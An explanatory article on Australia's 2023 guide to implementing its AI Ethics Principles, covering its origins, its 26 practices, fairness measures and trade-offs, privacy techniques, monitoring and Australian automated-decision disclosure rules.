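# Australia's 2023 guide to implementing its AI Ethics Principles

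## Where the guide came from and how it is built

*Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2023), by Reid, O'Callaghan and Lu, is a guide for businesses that want to use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. It is based on Australia's AI Ethics Principles (the Principles), eight voluntary principles that the Australian government published in 2019. The guide contains 26 practices for putting the Principles into effect, such as running a pilot study or having a person review a decision that a customer disputes. It also contains many software tools, templates, standards and other documents for carrying out the practices.

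Alistair Reid, Simon O'Callaghan and Yaya Lu of Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute on responsible AI, wrote the guide for the National AI Centre. The Centre is a government-funded body that promotes the adoption of AI, and CSIRO, the national science agency, ran it at the time. In its launch announcement of 22 June 2023, CSIRO (2023) called the guide the first major publication of the Responsible AI Network, a collaboration the Centre had recently set up to spread good practice.

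The guide's recommended citation lists Gradient Institute and CSIRO as its publishers, as does the Department of Finance's *Implementing Australia's AI ethics principles in government*, a later framework for public agencies, when it mentions the guide. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources did not commission the guide, although it is responsible for the Principles and the Centre has since become part of it. The guide was intended first for small and medium enterprises, and then for businesses in general. A Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text, provided they credit it and share the result on the same terms.

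### The eight Principles

The Principles date from 7 November 2019. Put plainly, the official text, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), comes to this:

- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI systems should do good for people, for society as a whole and for the natural world.
- Human-centred values: they should respect human rights, diversity and people's freedom to decide for themselves.
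- Fairness: they should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly.
- Privacy protection and security: they should respect privacy and keep data secure.
- Reliability and safety: they should work reliably for their intended purpose.
- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when they are dealing with an AI system, and when one significantly affects them.
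- Contestability: people whom a system significantly affects should have a timely way to challenge its use or its results.
- Accountability: identifiable people should answer for what a system does, and humans should be able to oversee it.

*Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*, the announcement by the Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, described the AI Ethics Principles as voluntary and as a complement to existing obligations. A company that ignores the fairness Principle faces no penalty under the Principles, though the same conduct may well break anti-discrimination law.

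The 2018–19 federal budget funded an ethics framework, according to Computerworld's *Banks, Telstra and Microsoft sign up for AI ethics 'trial'*. Data61, the data science arm of CSIRO, then produced a discussion paper in which Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed eight draft principles, and the government took written comments until 31 May 2019. The final list is mostly softer than the draft. It drops the requirements that systems produce more benefit than cost, do no harm and comply with the law, and it adds wellbeing, human-centred values, and reliability and safety. Dropping legal compliance changed nobody's duties, since the law applies anyway. More substantively, most of the draft used the word "must", where the final text uses "should". The draft would also have given a right of challenge to anyone affected by an algorithm, while the final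 contestability Principle covers only significant impacts.

The consultation drew 130 written responses. According to CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial*, respondents largely supported the approach but wanted pragmatic guidance on how to apply it. They were asking for something like the guide nearly four years before it appeared. Dawson and colleagues had also sketched a toolkit, and several of its items (impact assessments, outside review, regular monitoring, recourse for people affected) reappear among the 2023 guide's 26 practices.

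Businesses then tested the Principles in a pilot. NAB, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and the software firm Flamingo AI signed up at the start, and iTnews' *Telstra creates standards to govern AI buying, use* reports that six businesses eventually took part. After the pilot, Telstra had standards for both the AI it bought and the AI it built, and it began reviewing its arrangements with suppliers. CommBank's *Making AI fit for purpose* records that businesses found fairness hard to judge and measure. CEDA's *AI Principles to Practice* (2022) adds that they had difficulty making sure purchased systems were responsible and raising awareness among staff. CEDA, a think tank and foundation partner of the National AI Centre, heard broadly the same problems in workshops with its member organisations in late 2021 and early 2022.

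### The gap between principle and practice

A data scientist told that a lending model should be "fair" still does not know which groups to compare, what to measure, or how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Gradient Institute's *New guidance to help businesses implement responsible AI* presents the guide as an answer to this problem, arguing that high-level principles establish what an organisation intends but often do not directly help the people who build or oversee its systems. CSIRO's launch announcement made the same case with survey figures showing that 82 per cent of businesses believed they practised AI responsibly, but fewer than 24 per cent had measures in place to ensure it. A survey of 439 decision makers, reported in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023), also found fewer organisations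 using responsible AI practices in 2022 than in 2021.

Surveys of this kind show a gap but don't explain it, and an interview study from inside CSIRO is a better source for an explanation. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 of the agency's scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. All of them designed, developed or implemented systems with AI components, in fields such as health, agriculture and the environment. Each received a summary of the Principles beforehand and picked the three or four that mattered most in their own work. Three interviewers then asked how each chosen Principle had come up, what the participant had done about it, and what tools would have helped. The median interview lasted 37 minutes. The researchers then sorted the transcripts by Principle.

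Reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, privacy and security in 17, accountability in 13, wellbeing in 11, fairness in 10, contestability in 8 and human-centred values in 3. Participants chose the principles that were relevant to them, so these counts don't rank the principles by importance. For example, someone who models ecosystems makes few decisions about individual people, so questions of discrimination or appeal seldom arise.

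The more useful finding concerns conflicts between the Principles. Sanderson and colleagues describe several:

- Privacy against accuracy. Differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that nobody can work out an individual's record, may also make the resulting model less useful.
- Accuracy against explainability. One participant's team had at times chosen a slightly weaker model because it could explain the model's predictions.
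- Reliability against fairness. Medical researchers sometimes restrict their data to one ethnic group to make a pattern easier to find, which leaves open whether the system works for anyone else.
- Privacy against accountability. Finding out who was responsible for a failure may require information that the parties refuse to share.

The text of the Principles does not rank them. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper on the same interviews, reports that in many cases practitioners favoured one principle over the rest without bringing stakeholders together to weigh the value and the risk.

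The study is limited because its participants were volunteers, or people whom volunteers recommended, and all worked for one research agency. Their problems differ from those of, for example, a retailer buying a chatbot. Still, the findings probably reached the guide fairly directly, since Reid and colleagues thank Qinghua Lu and Liming Zhu, who co-wrote the companion paper, for regular discussions that helped shape their ideas. Two of the study's criticisms also fit what the guide tries to do. Sanderson and colleagues thought that the Principles were addressed more to users and affected people than to developers, and that developers should not have to settle the trade-offs alone.

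### Models, systems and the people who answer for them

Before describing any practices, Reid and colleagues distinguish the AI model from the AI system. A model is the learned component that makes predictions or recommendations, or generates content. A system is the model together with the rules, interfaces and people that turn its output into action. In their example, a company sends customers personalised offers. The model predicts how likely an offer is to persuade a given customer to buy. The system uses those predictions to choose an offer for each customer and sends it by text message.

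The distinction matters because a prediction can do harm only when someone acts on it. Suppose the model underestimates how well older customers respond to discounts. If the system sends discounts only to the customers with the highest scores, older people will pay more than others for the same goods. The same error does almost no harm if everyone gets the discount and the scores only determine who hears about it first. A team that tests only the model's accuracy cannot tell these two cases apart.

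The guide assigns responsibility to three roles. The system owner sets the system's objectives in line with the organisation's strategy and is accountable for whether the system is fit for purpose. The owner's job is mainly non-technical, and technical staff are supposed to explain what each design choice implies. The development team designs and builds the system to meet the owner's objectives. Senior directors set organisation-wide strategy, policy and incentives but do not decide on individual systems. This arrangement responds to the complaint about trade-offs by having developers identify conflicts, such as between privacy and accuracy, and having the owner decide them.

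Reid and colleagues expected that many readers would have no development team because they would buy their AI from a vendor. These buyers are still responsible for how the system behaves. They need to know about its algorithms, data and objectives, and ideally should help to specify them. A client who trusts the vendor to have taken care may be running risks that it cannot control but is ultimately accountable for. This warning is justified, given how often procurement came up in the pilots and in CEDA's workshops. A bank can follow it by requiring disclosure in a contract, but a small firm that subscribes to a standard product will usually have to accept whatever the vendor chooses to reveal. The guide offers little help to buyers whose vendors refuse to disclose more.

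### The practice template

Each Principle has its own chapter, with three or four practices:

| Principle | Practices in the guide |
| --- | --- |
| Wellbeing | Elicit potential impacts; assess impacts; set ethical objectives |
| Human-centred values | Design for human autonomy; achieve outcomes ethically; incorporate diversity |
| Fairness | Contextualise fairness; measure fairness; mitigate unfair impacts |
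| Privacy and security | Consult privacy and security experts; guard against attacks; collect as little personal information as possible; consider models designed to preserve privacy |
| Reliability and safety | Curate datasets; conduct pilot studies; monitor and evaluate continuously |
| Transparency and explainability | Make appropriate disclosures; enable external scrutiny; offer appropriate explanations |
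| Contestability | Understand contestability obligations; establish human review of contested decisions; support impacted individuals |
| Accountability | Raise awareness of responsible AI; establish roles and responsibilities; conduct independent external audits; create positive incentives |

For every practice, Reid and colleagues aim to explain what it involves and how it serves the Principle, and to identify who should apply it and when in the life of the system. They also aim to describe the types of resource available, point to examples with some advice on telling them apart, and note any gaps in the resources and ways around them.

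Continuous monitoring, a practice in the chapter on reliability and safety, illustrates the template. Monitoring is needed because conditions change after launch. The customers who use a system may come to differ from those in the training data, or the relationship that the model learned may shift, which is called concept drift. The development team measures performance, including ethical measures such as fairness, and the system owner oversees the results. Monitoring tools are either components of a larger data science platform or stand-alone products. TensorBoard mainly serves the training and validation of models, while SageMaker Model Monitor monitors models already in use on Amazon's platform and can send automatic alerts. Prometheus, an open-source tool, works with any platform, but developers must calculate their measurements elsewhere and feed them in. The guide then gives advice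 on choosing a tool, such as checking whether it sends company data to an outside server.

Monitoring tools tend not to account for sample size. A company that compares error rates across narrowly defined groups may have only a dozen decisions for some of them, too few to distinguish unfair treatment from chance. Reid and colleagues point this out but suggest no remedy. They recommend periodic audits, which are useful for other reasons but don't make small groups any larger.

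Other entries are less detailed. The one on positive incentives has a short argument and two suggestions, but no tool or template. The work is also divided unevenly among the three roles: system owners have a part in 21 of the 26 practices, development teams in 19 and senior directors in 9. This is a lot of work for a system owner in a small business, where one manager may own every system.

### How the practices were chosen

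Reid and colleagues call their selection of practices "pragmatic, but non-exhaustive" and their examples of resources "impactful and popular". They do not explain how they searched, what they left out, or how they judged impact. Popular tools probably have documentation and a community of users, but popularity is weak evidence that a tool prevents harm.

Reid and colleagues also report no trial in which organisations that adopted a practice did better than organisations that did not, although their conclusion refers to practices "that are today known to be effective" and Gradient Institute's chief executive used almost the same words at the launch. Many of the practices are plausible without a trial, such as testing a system on a small scale before releasing it widely. The case is less obvious for a workshop on potential harms or a questionnaire about social acceptability, which could use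 up staff time without changing the design. A year earlier, in their companion paper, Sanderson and colleagues had named the lack of empirically proven methods for turning principles into practice as an important limitation of the field.

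## Deciding what a system should do: impacts, values and fairness

Nine of the guide's 26 practices deal with what a system is for, whom it may harm and how it should treat different groups. They come under the first three Principles: wellbeing, human-centred values and fairness. For instance, a lender that wants software to screen loan applications would work through most of them before anyone trained a model.

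### Listing the possible effects

Reid and colleagues start from the view that almost any system that allocates resources or opportunities will help some people and hurt others. The system owner must first find out who those people are. The owner brings together lawyers, experts in the field and representatives of the people affected, tells them exactly what the system would do, and asks them to list as many possible effects as they can. The owner sorts the serious effects from the trivial ones later.

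The guide lists several aids for this. In Judgment Call, a Microsoft role-playing kit, team members write product reviews as if they were the people affected. The Ethics Canvas is a free template for a workshop on harms and benefits, and the Ethical OS Toolkit is a checklist of eight areas of risk. The ethical matrix, which the guide credits to a 2020 chapter by O'Neil and Gunn, is simpler still. The team draws a table with the affected groups on one side and the issues that might concern them on the other. A lender's matrix might begin like this:

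| | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | Use of personal data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | Lose access to credit | Take on debt they cannot repay | Lose control over private details |
| Loan officers | Face complaints about decisions they did not make | Have to chase missed payments | Handle sensitive records |
| Lender | Loses good customers | Loses money | Risks a breach of privacy law |

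The column on wrong approvals is probably the most useful, because a lender would count a bad loan as its own loss and might overlook the borrower left in debt. The team fills in the cells itself, so at this stage they contain only its guesses. The guide therefore treats the matrix as a starting point for deciding whom to consult.

Well-tested tools for this early work are scarce. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI and found evidence of some kind of validation for 82, counting even a hypothetical case study as validation. Of those 82, about 17 per cent dealt with the earliest stage, when an organisation asks whether an AI system would improve on what it does now, and fewer than 10 per cent dealt with the communities that a system affects. Only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, did both.

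### Assessing impacts

An impact assessment documents how large and how likely each possible effect of a system is. The system's owner uses it to judge whether the system does more good than harm, decide what to require of it, and assign responsibility for each risk. Reid and colleagues recommend starting before development, when changes cost less, and repeating the assessment after launch, because people may use the system in new ways. They point to templates from Microsoft, the AI Now Institute and the Canadian government, which requires its own version when it procures systems for internal use.

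An assessment holds only for the use it examined. In the guide's example, a business might use the same computer vision technology to manage its inventory and to watch people in its store. An inventory mistake means a wrong stock count, but a surveillance mistake could mean a false accusation of theft. Assessing each use separately is sound but demanding for general-purpose products, because staff can put one chatbot subscription to dozens of uses, some of which the owner will never hear about. The guide does ask owners to consider incorrect use, such as treating a chatbot as a search engine and believing a plausible but false answer.

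Reid and colleagues also say that a system should be compared with what the organisation could do instead, not with a perfect system that harms nobody. The alternatives are to keep the existing system, let staff decide by hand, apply a simple rule or deploy nothing. For example, if a screening model wrongly refuses 8 per cent of good applicants but loan officers wrongly refuse 12 per cent, rejecting the model would leave applicants worse off. Many organisations have never measured the errors of their manual process, so they would have to do that first. A better average can also hide a worse result for one group, so the owner still needs the fairness practices.

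The guide listed ISO 42005, an international standard for impact assessment, as under development. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published the first edition in May 2025, and an identical Australian edition, *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (Standards Australia, 2025), followed in September. The standard offers guidance to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems. According to its preview (ISO/IEC, 2025), it covers when to carry out an assessment, who should approve it, and how to document intended and unintended uses, benefits, harms and foreseeable misuse. It also includes an example template. The main drawback for a small firm is that ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the standard, while some of the templates in the guide are free.

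### Setting objectives that conflict

The guide recommends that once the owner knows the likely harms, they make ethical goals explicit design objectives alongside profit or accuracy. These objectives will often conflict, and choosing between them is an ethical judgement that no technical test can settle.

Reid and colleagues describe two methods for making such decisions. One is to pick a main objective and set limits on the others, such as "maximise profit, but keep the fairness gap below 15 points". The other is to value each objective on a common scale, add up the values and choose the design with the best total, which mathematicians call scalarisation.

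An invented example shows how the two methods work. A lender has three possible designs. The fairness gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates, in percentage points. The last three columns give the profit after subtracting a price for each point of the gap.

| Design | Profit | Fairness gap | Score at price 0.2 | Score at price 0.5 | Score at price 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
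| First | 100 | 30 | **94** | 85 | 70 |
| Second | 94 | 12 | 91.6 | **88** | 82 |
| Third | 88 | 4 | 87.2 | 86 | **84** |

With a cap of 15 points, the lender rules out the first design and chooses the second, the more profitable of the remaining two. With a cap of 10, only the third design qualifies. A cap is easy to explain and check, but the guide notes that it does not improve the ethical objective as much as the business one. Under a cap of 15, for example, a team gains nothing by reducing the gap from 12 points to 4.

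A price rewards every reduction in the gap, but according to the guide, setting the price is at least as hard as deciding the original trade-off. In the example, the choice switches from the first design to the second at a price of one third, and from the second to the third at 0.75. So an owner who is unsure whether a point of fairness is worth 0.3 or 0.4 units of profit is also unsure whether to accept a gap of 30 points or 12. Few people have a view on the exchange rate, but most could say which of the three designs they prefer.

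A fixed price also gives every point the same weight, though an owner may care far more about the first 18 points of improvement than the last 8. It can miss reasonable compromises too. Suppose the lender adds a fourth design with a profit of 91 and a gap of 9. A cap of 10 would select it, but no price would, because at every price either the second or the third design scores higher.

The guide's preferred alternative is software that shows the owner the available options and helps them choose. Its example is the AI Impact Control Panel, Gradient Institute's own proof of concept. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices can depend on the order in which they see the options, and that people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. An owner who sees the first design first may think of the second as a loss of 6 in profit. The NAUTILUS method is meant to avoid this by starting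 from a poor design and offering a series of improvements, so that the owner never has to give anything up.

### Autonomy, means and diversity

The chapter on human-centred values covers designing for autonomy, which means letting people make their own decisions without deception, manipulation or unjustified surveillance. The guide suggests explaining the system to its users, asking for consent, avoiding misleading interface designs and giving people some control over the algorithm. That control can be simple, like a thumbs-up button on a music service, or more elaborate, like Google's advertising settings. More control doesn't always help, because people who face too many settings tend to get tired and accept the defaults.

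The guide directs this practice only to the development team, which is odd given how much the default matters. Whether a service personalises advertising by default is a business decision, so under the guide's own division of roles the system owner should make it.

The owner has to justify how a system gets its results, because a beneficial outcome doesn't excuse an unscrupulous method. The guide points to human rights conventions and to a short test in the code of conduct of Westpac, an Australian bank, in which staff consider whether they would be comfortable explaining the idea to a friend or relative. This test can quickly catch an obviously bad idea, but it is much less reliable in closer cases, since the people answering are often those who want the project to go ahead. The guide also recommends focus groups and public consultation, which bring in people with less of a stake in the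 project.

Diversity, the third practice in the chapter, applies to the people a business consults, the data it uses and the teams it hires. The guide's best example is facial recognition, which the public generally regards as risky but which blind and visually impaired people have welcomed because it helps them with everyday tasks. A team that consulted only one of these groups would get the wrong impression of the technology. Reid and colleagues add that designers have to act on what they hear. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of practitioners by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), companies have involved users more since 2023, but typically only after settling the main features, which is often an obstacle to acting on what users say.

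### Deciding what fairness means

No single definition of fairness suits every system, so the guide recommends that the owner work out what it means in each case. Affected people and experts should help, and the definition should fit within values that senior directors set. For a lender, this includes deciding which groups to compare and whether a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong approval. Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist and a method from a consortium of the Monetary Authority of Singapore provide questions to work through.

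The development team then needs a measure. The guide names two common ones, demographic parity and equalised odds, but does not give their formulas. In the standard notation, *Ŷ* = 1 means that the system approves an applicant, *Y* = 1 means that the applicant would repay, *A* is the applicant's group, and the vertical bar means "given that":

- Demographic parity: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = b). Both groups have the same approval rate.
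- Equalised odds: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = y, *A* = a) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = y, *A* = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0. People who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do people who would default.

These can require opposite decisions, even though they sound similar. For example, a hypothetical lender might have 100 applicants in each of two groups, of whom 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay.

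| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved by a perfect predictor | 60 | 30 |
| Approved under equal rates | 45 | 45 |
| Would repay, but refused under equal rates | 15 | 0 |
| Would default, but approved under equal rates | 0 | 15 |

In both groups, a perfect predictor approves everyone who would repay and nobody who would default, so it meets equalised odds. It fails demographic parity by 30 points. Approving the best 45 applicants in each group achieves parity, but the lender then refuses 15 people in group A who would have repaid and lends to 15 people in group B who will default. This fails equalised odds, because 75 per cent of the applicants in group A who would repay get a loan, compared with all of those in group B.

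Better technology cannot remove this conflict, so the owner has to choose. If a system approves a share *t* of the people who would repay and a share *f* of those who would default, and these shares are the same in both groups, it approves 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* of group A and 0.3*t* + 0.7*f* of group B. The difference is 0.3(*t* − *f*), which is zero only when *t* equals *f*. The system would then approve people who would default as often as people who would repay, so it would be useless as a predictor.

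The right choice depends on facts outside the table. If group B repays less often because lenders have long charged it higher interest, using equalised odds leaves the effect of that history in place. But using parity results in 15 people defaulting, and the guide uses almost the same case to warn that standard measures rarely account for long-term harm.

Some tools help users choose a fairness measure through a series of questions. The Fairness Compass, a decision tree from the insurer AXA, directs users to demographic parity when they have no trustworthy record of the correct decisions. Reid and colleagues point out that it does so because the data support no other measure, and that the owner may not want parity. They think it is more flexible for owners and developers to work together to translate the owner's intention into a measure.

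### Reducing unfairness

If the measure reveals a problem, the guide warns, deleting the protected attribute (a characteristic such as sex or race on which the law restricts discrimination) from the data gives false security. Other information, such as occupation, postcode or gaps in employment, often reveals much the same thing, so the model can still treat the groups differently. Deletion can even make matters worse. If part-time work predicts default among men but not among women, a model without data on applicants' sex may penalise women for working part-time.

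The guide describes three kinds of mitigation that work better:

- Before training, developers transform the data to weaken the link between the protected attribute and the outcome that the model predicts. Several systems can then share the same corrected data, provided they need the same kind of fairness.
- During training, they have the model optimise a fairness measure along with accuracy. This brings back the problem of caps and prices, and it requires access to the training process.
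- After training, they adjust the decisions. Approving 45 people in each group is an adjustment of this kind. It is easy to carry out, but it usually requires the protected attribute at the moment of decision, and it comes close to positive discrimination, which is controversial in some settings.

Developers can also collect better data about groups that the records cover poorly, or change what the model predicts. A hiring model trained on managers' past ratings, for example, predicts who managers would rate highly, which may differ from who would do the job well.

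Most of the software for this work is free. AI Fairness 360, from IBM, has the larger collection of measures and ten mitigation methods, but users often have to read academic papers to find out what a method is for. Fairlearn has six methods and much clearer documentation, so it is probably the better choice for a team without a specialist. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, summarises standard measures for a file of decisions and explains why each might indicate a problem. The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, has since criticised some of these toolkits.

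Reid and colleagues acknowledge that such tools have limits. Most compare averages across groups and do not check whether two similar individuals are treated the same. They also need data on protected attributes, which many businesses don't hold. Collecting that data may create legal or privacy risks, and guessing the attributes is also risky. Measures based on errors also need a reliable record of the correct decision. If that record is biased, as with the managers' ratings, a model that reproduces the bias will pass the test.

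Buyers of finished models have the fewest options, because the vendor has already chosen the design and the training data. They may still adjust the model's decisions afterwards, but only if it provides confidence scores. This is a serious gap, because many of the guide's readers were expected to buy their AI. The methods also apply only to classification (sorting cases into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse") and regression (predicting a number), so they are of little use to a business whose main AI system is a chatbot.

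### Whether the toolkits help

Practitioners seem to use fairness toolkits more than they did when the guide came out. In their review, Deng and colleagues found that few participants in studies from before 2022 were familiar with these toolkits, while many in studies from 2023 onwards had adopted them and adapted them to their own work. *Bita* (2025), which presents a conversational assistant for fairness testing, describes adoption as still limited. The difference may come partly from who takes part in the studies. Most studies in the review relied on interviews, and people who agree to discuss responsible AI probably use such tools more than their colleagues do.

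Deng and colleagues report that, across interviews from 2021 to 2025, practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits often did not understand how the main measures differ. Some removed sex from the data, which the guide warns against. In a 2023 study, many practitioners computed every available measure without knowing what each one meant, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked. This casts doubt on the guide's suggestion to evaluate many measures as a safety net when the owner doesn't know which to focus on. With many measures to choose from, a team can nearly always find one that its model passes. Agreeing on the measure before seeing the results would reduce this risk.

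Better teaching material might help. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) describes a study in which 11 practitioners asked for more explanation of fairness concepts within toolkits. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners at start-ups and small businesses said they saw the value of checking for bias, but the pressure to survive left them little time for it. Generative AI has made checking harder, since a chatbot can produce an enormous range of answers and it is often unclear which groups they affect.

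This evidence does not establish whether a team with a toolkit builds a fairer system than a team without one. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments, and most of the rest recorded what practitioners said about their own work.

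## Running a system and answering for it: data, testing, explanation, appeal and accountability

The other 17 practices come under the five remaining Principles: privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, contestability, and accountability. They concern the data a system uses, how well it works once people depend on it, and what someone can do when it decides against them. Reid and colleagues divide them among the three roles like this:

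| Who carries it out | Practices |
| --- | --- |
| Directors, owner and developers | Support impacted individuals; raise awareness of responsible AI; establish roles and responsibilities; conduct independent external audits |
| Directors and owner | Consult privacy and security experts; understand contestability obligations |
| Owner and developers | Collect as little personal information as possible; curate datasets; conduct pilot studies; monitor and evaluate continuously; enable external scrutiny |
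| Directors only | Create positive incentives |
| Owner only | Make appropriate disclosures; establish human review of contested decisions |
| Developers only | Guard against attacks; consider models designed to preserve privacy; offer appropriate explanations |

### Using less personal data

Privacy and security specialists have established methods, so the guide mostly advises businesses to consult them. Its more specific advice is data minimisation, which means using only the records and attributes that a system needs, so that a business holds less data that could be stolen. Software can also trim the inputs of an existing model, for example by replacing exact ages with age ranges, and help the owner weigh the gain in privacy against the loss in performance.

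Data minimisation conflicts with measuring fairness. A lender that doesn't record ethnicity cannot compare approval rates between ethnic groups. Reid and colleagues suggest that the lender use a separate dataset, from people who consent and are paid, only for testing, so that the model never receives the protected attribute. This is sensible, but the paid volunteers may be few and may differ from loan applicants.

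The lender also has to consider privacy law. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that Australian organisations may collect only personal information that is reasonably necessary, and must take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify it when they no longer need it. The privacy regulator stressed data minimisation again in May 2026 and added AI examples, according to RIMPA's *OAIC Updates Privacy Guidance on Personal Information Collection* (2026). A lender that collects ethnicity for fairness tests should therefore be ready to show why it is needed.

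The guide names four classes of attack that developers should test for. Evasion alters an input to change the output, poisoning corrupts the training data, inference reconstructs that data from the model's outputs, and extraction reveals how the model works. Inference is also a privacy problem, because the training data may be customers' records. Differential privacy and federated learning, two of the techniques in the guide, reduce the exposure of such records.

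### Differential privacy and federated learning

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a published result or a trained model. The guide describes it only in words. In the standard definition, a method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results:

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

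A smaller ε gives more privacy. One person's record can make a result at most about 11 per cent more likely when ε is 0.1, but up to 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1.

A smaller ε also requires more random noise, which makes the results less accurate. Suppose a lender publishes the number of customers in each suburb who have defaulted. One person can change a count by at most 1, and a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 divided by ε. The typical error is then 1.4 when ε is 1, and 14 when ε is 0.1. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 20 useless. Small groups therefore lose the most accuracy, and their treatment is also the hardest to check. The guide lists toolkits from Microsoft and Google but gives no advice on choosing ε.

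Federated learning lets several organisations, such as banks, train a model together without pooling their data. A coordinator sends each bank the current model, each bank uses its own customers' records to calculate an update, and the coordinator combines the updates and repeats the process. The records stay with each bank, but Reid and colleagues warn that a dishonest participant can still extract private information from the updates.

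A linear model trained on squared error shows why. The update to each weight from a single customer's record is proportional to the prediction error multiplied by the corresponding attribute, while the update to the constant term is proportional to the error alone. Dividing each weight's update by the constant term's update therefore gives the customer's exact attributes. Averaging updates over many customers hides individuals better, and the banks can also add differential privacy, though this usually reduces accuracy.

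### Data, pilots and monitoring

Data curation means choosing, documenting, cleaning and maintaining the data that developers use to train and test a model. Reid and colleagues recommend finding out why an organisation first collected the data and how conditions at the time differed from those of the planned use. They also note that filling in missing values requires assumptions, which the team should justify. For instance, if a lender fills every blank income field with the average income, it may overstate the earnings of casual workers. With flexible models such as deep neural networks, better data can improve results more than a better algorithm.

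The next step is a pilot, a test on a limited scale. People in a pilot can still suffer harm, so the guide calls for safeguards. It also notes that conditions may change at full scale, since pilot participants may be paid volunteers who have signed a waiver. Pilots are good at finding common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If a fault affects one customer in 500, a pilot with 200 customers has only about a one in three chance of including an affected customer.

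After launch, monitoring should detect changes in who applies (dataset shift), such as when a lender starts advertising to students. It should also detect changes in how applicants' details relate to repayment (concept drift). For example, if interest rates rise, an income that used to cover the repayments may no longer do so.

Dataset shift is easier to detect than concept drift because it appears in the loan applications. To detect concept drift, a lender has to see who repays, which can take months or years, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A monitoring dashboard may therefore look normal long after a lending model has begun to fail.

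The guide's warning about small samples also matters here. Suppose a lender approves 15 of 30 applicants in a subgroup, a rate of 50 per cent. The usual approximation for the 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.18

The margin is about 18 percentage points either way, so the underlying approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 68 per cent. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 385 decisions. Even if a lender treats 20 subgroups alike, testing them all at this level should produce about one false alarm by chance. Showing the margin next to each figure would help. Combining several months of decisions would also help, but the lender would notice real problems later.

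### Telling people about automated decisions

Suppose a lender's system refuses a loan to a nurse who started a better-paid job four months ago. Her file also contains an unpaid bill that belongs to someone else with the same name. She first needs to know that software played a part in the decision.

Under the guide, system owners should tell people when they are dealing with AI, and publish more about systems with greater effects. Its examples include Helsinki's and Amsterdam's public registers of AI systems, and fact sheets that describe a system's purpose, data and limits. Openness does not ensure quality, though. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, consulted the public before using a grading algorithm in 2020, and the algorithm still proved unfit for purpose.

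The 2023 guide also told readers to watch a government review that had made 116 proposals for reforming privacy law. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *One small step*, the first legislation to come out of that review was the *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024*, which became law on 10 December 2024. Its rules on automated decisions take effect on 10 December 2026.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, sets out the rules in OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026). They apply when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. The program must use the person's information, and the decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect their rights or interests. The organisation's privacy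 policy then has to state:

- the kinds of personal information the program uses
- the kinds of decisions it makes alone
- the kinds of decisions that people make with its substantial help.

The rules cover ordinary software as well as AI. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that organisations cannot avoid them just by having a person approve each result, because a program's score or recommendation may still be a key factor. The rules also cover decisions that an older system makes after the start date, according to OAIC's *APP Guidelines* (2025). The regulator can issue fines or seek court penalties of up to $330,000 for policies that do not comply, as LSJ's *The countdown is on for automated decision making transparency requirements* reports. However, the Privacy Act mainly covers government agencies and organisations with a turnover above $3 million,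 so many of the small businesses the guide was written for are probably exempt.

The nurse might learn from the policy that the lender uses software to assess applications and that the software takes account of employment and credit history, but she will not learn why it refused her. The federal rules give her no right to contest the decision, request information about it or receive notice of it. *Automated decision-making transparency* (Rountree, Bloch and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger Western Australian law, which began on 1 July 2026. Organisations covered by that law must notify people, explain on request how they use automation, and let people ask for human intervention. According to HSF Kramer, the federal government has indicated support for a right to request meaningful information about significant automated decisions, but has left it for a later round of reform.

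Disclosure duties work only if organisations follow them. In October 2025 the OAIC checked 23 government agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions and already had publication duties under freedom of information law. Only 17 per cent disclosed that they automated decisions. For 74 per cent, the regulator could not tell from public sources whether they did, though some of those agencies may not have used their authority.

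### Explaining a decision

Reid and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it reaches its decisions, as with a short list of rules. A system is explainable if the organisation can give people a useful account of its decisions, even if they cannot follow the calculations. Explanations of a complex model simplify it, so they may be wrong.

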